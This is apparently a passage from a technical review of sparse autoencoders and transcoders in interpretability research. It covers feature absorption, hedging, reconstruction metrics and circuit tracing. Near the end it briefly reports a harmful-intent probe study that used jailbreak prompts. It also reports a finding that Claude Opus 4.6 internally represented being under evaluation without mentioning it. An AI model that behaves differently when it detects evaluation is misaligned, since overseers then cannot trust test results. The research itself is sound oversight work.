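If only the parent is present, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 the value 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. If both are present, latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is again exact. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and only the sparsity cost changes:

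| Features present | Probability | Latent values at δ = 0 | Latent values at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.20 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Average sparsity cost | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In general, the sparsity penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ is the probability that only the parent is. If the child ever occurs, the penalty falls steadily as δ rises.

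The proof allows latent 2's decoder direction to be longer than one, which most SAEs do not. The conclusion still holds when both decoder directions are fixed at length one. Latent 2 then needs the value √(1 + δ²) for the same reconstruction, or about 1.41 at δ = 1. Absorption then lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27, a smaller reduction than in the proof.

The argument compares solutions within one family, chosen in advance, so it does not rule out a better solution outside that family or show that training will end up at δ = 1. The toy experiments provide some of the missing evidence. The team trained an SAE with four latents on data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the right-hand column of the table.

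A second toy experiment used BatchTopK, a design that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of using a sparsity penalty. Absorption appeared there too, because an SAE that represents two features with one latent can use the freed latent for something else.

Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it didn't fire at all if the parent was weak enough. A merged latent represents the parent and child in fixed proportions, so the parent's latent supplies the difference. When the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 in the joint cases. Some absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy, though a strict hierarchy makes it worse.

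### How a latent can miss a direction that is there

In the comments on the September post, Joseph Miller asked how the latent could stay silent on "snake" if the activation for that word contains the "starts with S" direction and the latent's encoder reads that direction. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the project, didn't know the answer but guessed that the encoder might learn something like "starts with S, and not snake, and not sun".

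At full absorption, the encoder direction in the later proof is f₁ − f₂, the parent feature's direction minus the child's. For an activation f₁ + f₂, the parent contributes 1 and the child contributes −1, so the latent's value is zero even though the parent's direction is fully present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an encoder to subtract many child directions in this way.

This works only because the encoder and decoder weights can differ. If they had to be the same, latent 1 would write f₁ − f₂ whenever it fired, spoiling the reconstruction of ordinary S words. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tying the weights can prevent absorption. Nearly all recent SAEs leave them untied, and a commenter pointed out that nobody really knew how much tying would hurt performance in modern designs.

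In the proof, the decoder direction of latent 1 is exactly f₁, no matter how severe the absorption is. A latent's decoder direction can therefore match a direction the model uses, even if the latent's activations are a poor guide to when the model uses it.

Bloom stressed in the same thread that the finding was "about how SAEs obscure how models work", and called absorption a measurement error. The probe's success supports this, because it shows that the information is in the activation even when the latent doesn't fire. Another commenter asked why the team called absorption pathological, since "starts with E, except elephant" is a definite meaning and perhaps only the label is wrong. The reply was that the exceptions make circuits harder to describe. A diagram of how the model spells words with E would need the general latent plus separate latents for "Europe", "elephant" and many other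 words, even though the model may use one variable for all of them.

Others worried that spelling is an odd ability for a language model and might not be typical. The team expected absorption wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, as "noun" accompanies "dog", but had not tested this. Bussmann and colleagues later found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. So absorption isn't confined to spelling, but the rates for Gemma-2-2B all come from the first-letter test.

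### Remedies and what they cost

Bart Bussmann, of the meta-SAE team, suggested in the comments training an SAE and a meta-SAE together as adversaries. The meta-SAE would be trained to break the SAE's latents into parts, and the SAE would be trained to learn latents that are hard to break down. That might remove "starts with L" from the "lion" latent, but with worse sparsity or reconstruction. Bloom thought this was the wrong direction because it relied even more on sparsity and on a single decomposition, when the data might not have that structure. Bloom preferred a decomposition with several layers, or many different decompositions and a quick way to tell which was useful in a given context.

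*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, April 2026) tested a method very close to Bussmann's on GPT-2 large. Training penalizes the SAE for each decoder direction that a meta-SAE can reconstruct easily, and alternates between the two networks. The average correlation between latents' firing was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary SAE, and a score for how well a language model could describe the latents was 7.6% higher. Reconstruction error was also 9.3% higher. Inserting the reconstruction into the model raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse.

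Levinson did not measure absorption, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Bussmann was right. The clearest examples also show latents splitting by word sense, as when one latent for "too" became two, for "too hot" and "me too". That doesn't make a general latent fire in the cases it had been missing.

The remedy with the best evidence, the Matryoshka SAE, is closer to Bloom's preference. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including the one before. Training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the toy example holds only the parent's latent. When both features are present, its squared error is 1 if that latent fires and 2 if it stays off, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. For a small λ, the lower sparsity penalty from staying off doesn't offset the larger error, so the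 parent's latent keeps firing.

Noa Nabeshima published a version of this, called a Matryoshka SAE, in late 2024, and Bussmann, Leask and Neel Nanda independently published another a week later. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the three reported an absorption rate of about 0.03 for their largest SAEs on layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, against 0.29 for ordinary SAEs. In the joint 2025 paper, the rate for the larger SAEs on layer 12 was 0.05, against 0.49. The Matryoshka SAE also used one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE used three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

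These drawbacks are small, but there is another that the absorption rate can't measure. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what they call hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents for the features in its data. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child with the same probabilities as in the table above. The latent learned the parent's direction plus the child's at about a quarter of the strength, because a slightly wrong reconstruction of both features has a lower error than an exact reconstruction of the parent alone.

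Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging decreased with width but never disappeared. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE act as very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Weighting the dictionaries differently in training balances the two problems better but eliminates neither. A Matryoshka SAE's general latents therefore fire more reliably, but their directions may include more of other features.

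In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for almost the opposite effect. They ask when one latent for a parent such as "fruit" gives a lower loss than separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k children are present, each with the parent's direction plus its own part of length α. Separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of λk. The parent latent alone has a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so its total loss is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two children and α = 0.5, that threshold is 0.5. If only one child is present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss.

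Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, and in 12 of 16 settings the SAEs switched from children to parent close to the predicted point. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, word families with a higher predicted threshold also leaned less towards the parent, including families the researchers had held back while designing the measure. They designed it after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mostly on family size. They explicitly distinguish their effect from the gaps in the first-letter latents, so the formula doesn't predict when the "starts with S" latent will fail to fire on "short".

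## What reconstruction scores measure, and transcoders as an alternative

In the absorption proof, the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, no matter how many cases one latent takes over from another, so a reconstruction score can't detect absorption. Researchers in 2024 still compared SAEs mainly by reconstruction score, usually at a fixed L0. Some reported the error between the activation and its reconstruction. Others replaced the activation with its reconstruction partway through the model, ran the later layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

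### Loss recovered

A model's prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let L_model be the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero the loss with zeros in place of the activation. Then

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

A score of 1 means that inserting the SAE does not worsen the model's predictions, and 0 means that it worsens them as much as replacing the activations with zeros. The eight GPT-2 SAEs from the stitching experiments score between 0.915 and 0.980, so their reconstructions look nearly complete.

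*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argued in the second half of 2024 that scores like these hide severe damage. In the replies, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in which the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros in place of the activations. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11 = 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but it has lowered the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 5%. The score is high only because the zeroed model does worse than picking tokens at random, which would give a loss of 10.8 with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

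The score also depends on how much the baseline raises the loss. If the zeros raised it only to 4, as they might for a component the model can partly do without, the same rise from 2 to 3 would score 50%. Bushnaq complained that papers do not always report the baseline, which readers need to work out how good the reconstruction was.

### Converting the loss into training compute

Bushnaq proposed estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to a loss of L_SAE. Loss falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute grows, so one can read the amount off that curve.

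A simplified curve shows how much the choice of scale matters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language model training implies, roughly, that the loss is a floor of 1.7 plus a term proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. For a model with a loss of 2 and a zeroed loss of 13, this gives:

| Loss with the SAE inserted | Loss recovered | Compute of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 99% | about 1/10 |
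| 2.5 | 95% | about 1/700 |
| 3 | 91% | about 1/18,000 |

These fractions are illustrative and would change with the curve, but they show Bushnaq's point that the same increase in loss is much worse for a good model than for a bad one. On this curve, raising the loss from 2 to 2.5 undoes a 700-fold increase in compute, while raising it from 4.5 to 5 undoes only a threefold increase.

The best real figure Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for an SAE with 16 million latents that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. EleutherAI reports the same result as a loss equivalent to training GPT-4 with 90% less compute. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would score between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at several layers, which may degrade the model's performance further.

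A large model can lose much of its computation and still predict most tokens, because common words and stock phrases need little of it. An SAE that captured only 10% or 50% of the model's features might therefore raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. If so, the missing features could include much of what distinguishes a large model from a small one. That would be a problem for any plan to catalogue the model's features and check each one.

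Leo Gao, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, agreed with Bushnaq and called loss recovered with a zero baseline "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also accepted the problem but said that finding the right curve for a model is usually hard. Another weakness of the conversion is that a model with an SAE inserted may fail at different things from a smaller model with the same loss. One reader suggested comparing the degraded model's exam results subject by subject, and Bushnaq recommended talking to it for a while to see how it is worse.

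### Good reconstruction is not enough either

A sparsity constraint, which is meant to stop an SAE from copying the neurons, still allows other trivial solutions. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average, explained 72–87% of the variance. This is comparable to basic SAEs, although k-means doesn't break an activation into parts. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance while recovering 9% of the true features.

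Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the model's units. High error is better evidence that they leave something out, unless the encoder is just bad at choosing which latents to activate. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tested that possibility by searching for better latent values separately for each input. This only slightly reduced the part of the error that a linear function of the activation could not predict, so the dictionary itself seems to be a large part of the problem.

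### Judging SAEs by what they are good for

Nanda replied to Bushnaq that SAEs might be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and that researchers should pay more attention to how SAEs perform on tasks. Such work had just begun. In August 2024 Karvonen and colleagues published tests of SAEs on small language models that had learned chess and Othello from game records. A program can list every true fact about the board after each move, such as a knight on F3, so the researchers could measure how well single latents matched these facts and how much of the board they could recover from the latents together. The SAEs captured many of the facts, but linear probes recovered the board more accurately.

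Even here, the researchers had to choose which facts to count as the true features. That choice can go wrong, as in the earlier Othello result, where probes for "my" and "your" pieces succeeded but probes for black and white pieces did not.

Karvonen and others followed this in 2025 with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes absorption, classification with a few latents, and removing specific knowledge from a model. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. Newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction loss at a given sparsity but did not consistently do better on most SAEBench tasks. The Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, explains slightly less variance than an ordinary SAE but has far less absorption.

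In the negative result mentioned earlier, from March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders gave an advantage on a task that matters for safety. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals, and some harmful-looking prompts came with a harmless instruction, such as counting the words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

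The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including directions that reflect chance patterns in the training data. If the latents are the model's concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The linear probe instead did better, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

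The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. The score fell by only 0.0018 on new prompts like those in training, but it fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the probe ranked roughly 5% of pairs wrongly instead of fewer than 0.1%. So the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, and an ordinary test set would hardly have shown the loss.

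SAEs did help find mistakes in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly biased against SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in other datasets (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). Across a wide range of datasets, their SAE classifiers did not consistently beat simple baselines, even when data was scarce or mislabelled and SAEs would be expected to do better.

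*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier successes with sparse autoencoders: removing bias from a classifier, discovering misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and switching off latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which worked better than the baselines. Each is a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

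Smith and colleagues admit that they can't tell why the SAEs lost, so it is unclear how much this result shows about whether latents are real units. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Or "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in Gemma, and the probe may have found a useful mixture of many concepts. In that case, even an SAE whose latents were exactly the model's variables could lose to a probe trained on labels. The fall in score on the reconstructions is easier to interpret, because it shows that reconstruction loses information, whatever the model's units are.

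DeepMind's team deprioritized basic SAE research after these results. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where progress is measurable. Similarly, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long focused on decomposing models into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety within 18 months.

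Some newer tools are still trained to reconstruct activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented itself as being under evaluation without mentioning it in its output. The method doesn't produce a list of latents, so the question of whether latents are canonical doesn't apply to it.

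### Imitating the computation instead of the activation

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda posted their work on transcoders, an alternative to SAEs, on the forum on 30 April 2024, and the paper followed in June. A transcoder replaces an MLP, the part of each layer that passes every token's activation through a set of neurons and adds the result back to the activation.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use almost the same network as an SAE but change the loss. If x is the input to the MLP, TC(x) the transcoder's output and zᵢ the value of latent i, training minimises

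‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

An SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active latents. This partly answers Apollo's objection that activations alone can't identify the features a model uses, because the training target now includes a step of the model's computation.

In practice, transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose a researcher instead has one SAE before an MLP and another after it. An early latent affects a later one through many neurons, each with its own threshold, so the effect varies with the input. By intervening on one sentence, the researcher may find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but still won't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without this effect.

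With transcoders the effect has a simple form. Latent i in an earlier layer has the value zᵢ and adds zᵢdᵢ to the activation, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. Latent j in a later layer reads the activation with its encoder direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the text, so a researcher can compute the second from the weights once for every pair of latents. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5 and latent i has the value 4, latent i adds 2 to the input of latent j in any sentence. The same calculation works for tokens in the model's vocabulary. The tokens with the strongest direct effect on one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers could identify it as a latent for mainly Polish surnames without reading any text that activated it.

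Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on randomly chosen latents without looking at the text. Working backwards from one latent, they found contributions from semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years, and guessed that it fired on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess. They could explain a latent from its causes inside the model, while most SAE work had explained latents only from the texts that activate them.

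In this factorisation, a large product means that latent i would contribute strongly to latent j if it fired, but the two might never fire in the same text. Contributions can also reach a later latent through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The method can trace these contributions, but it takes as given which tokens attend to which and doesn't explain that part of the computation.

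### Transcoders against SAEs, and the greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, using GPT-2 small and Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the same sparsity, the transcoders raised the prediction loss no more than the SAEs did. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

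They also judged 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, a difference well within chance. But 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents.

The most detailed case concerns how GPT-2 small continues a sentence like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The next two digits should be greater than 37, and earlier research had traced much of this ability to the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt and ranked the transcoder's latents, and separately the MLP's neurons, by how much their values varied. Then they kept only the top few of each and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the latents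 preserved the behaviour better than the neurons. The three latents that varied most each fired on a certain range of years and raised the probability of later years.

The 24th latent broke the pattern by making performance drop sharply, apparently because it raises all two-digit numbers about equally, and the researchers also reported results without it. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP. The case therefore supports a short, approximate account of what the MLP does here but leaves open whether the MLP itself works by sorting years into ranges.

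Transcoders in general can match a model's output without matching the mechanism that produces it. If the model applies a rule, a wide transcoder could reproduce the results by storing many separate cases, and its outputs would look like the rule's on the training texts.

Sparsity also creates the same incentives in transcoders as in sparse autoencoders. A transcoder's latent for "short" can also write the "starts with S" direction, so that the general "starts with S" latent stays off, as in the absorption proof. The loss also doesn't prevent feature splitting or compound latents like "blue square".

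### Circuit tracing

EleutherAI researchers compared transcoders and SAEs again in early 2025, and the transcoder latents scored higher on automated tests of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. The researchers also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term W_skip x to the output. This reduced the error without making the latents less interpretable, but the linear term's contribution belongs to no latent, so it adds to the part of the computation that the list of latents leaves out.

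In March 2025 Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention supports a claim about what the model uses, in Lee and colleagues' sense.

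But with the transcoders in place of the MLPs, the substitute model's top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time. To explain a particular answer, the team had to add the transcoders' error back in as unexplained nodes in the diagram. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They list splitting and absorption among the method's limitations, and they grouped related latents by hand to make the diagrams readable. The Texas result shows that a group of latents can correspond to something the model uses, but the boundaries between those latents may still be a product of how the transcoders were trained.

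In March 2025, DeepMind's team was also pessimistic about transcoders and did not expect them to transform the field soon. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second model to approximate it. The main evidence concerns InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If it holds there, the neurons that Bushnaq considered hopeless would be better candidates for real units than any latent, because the model computes with them by construction and there is no reconstruction error.
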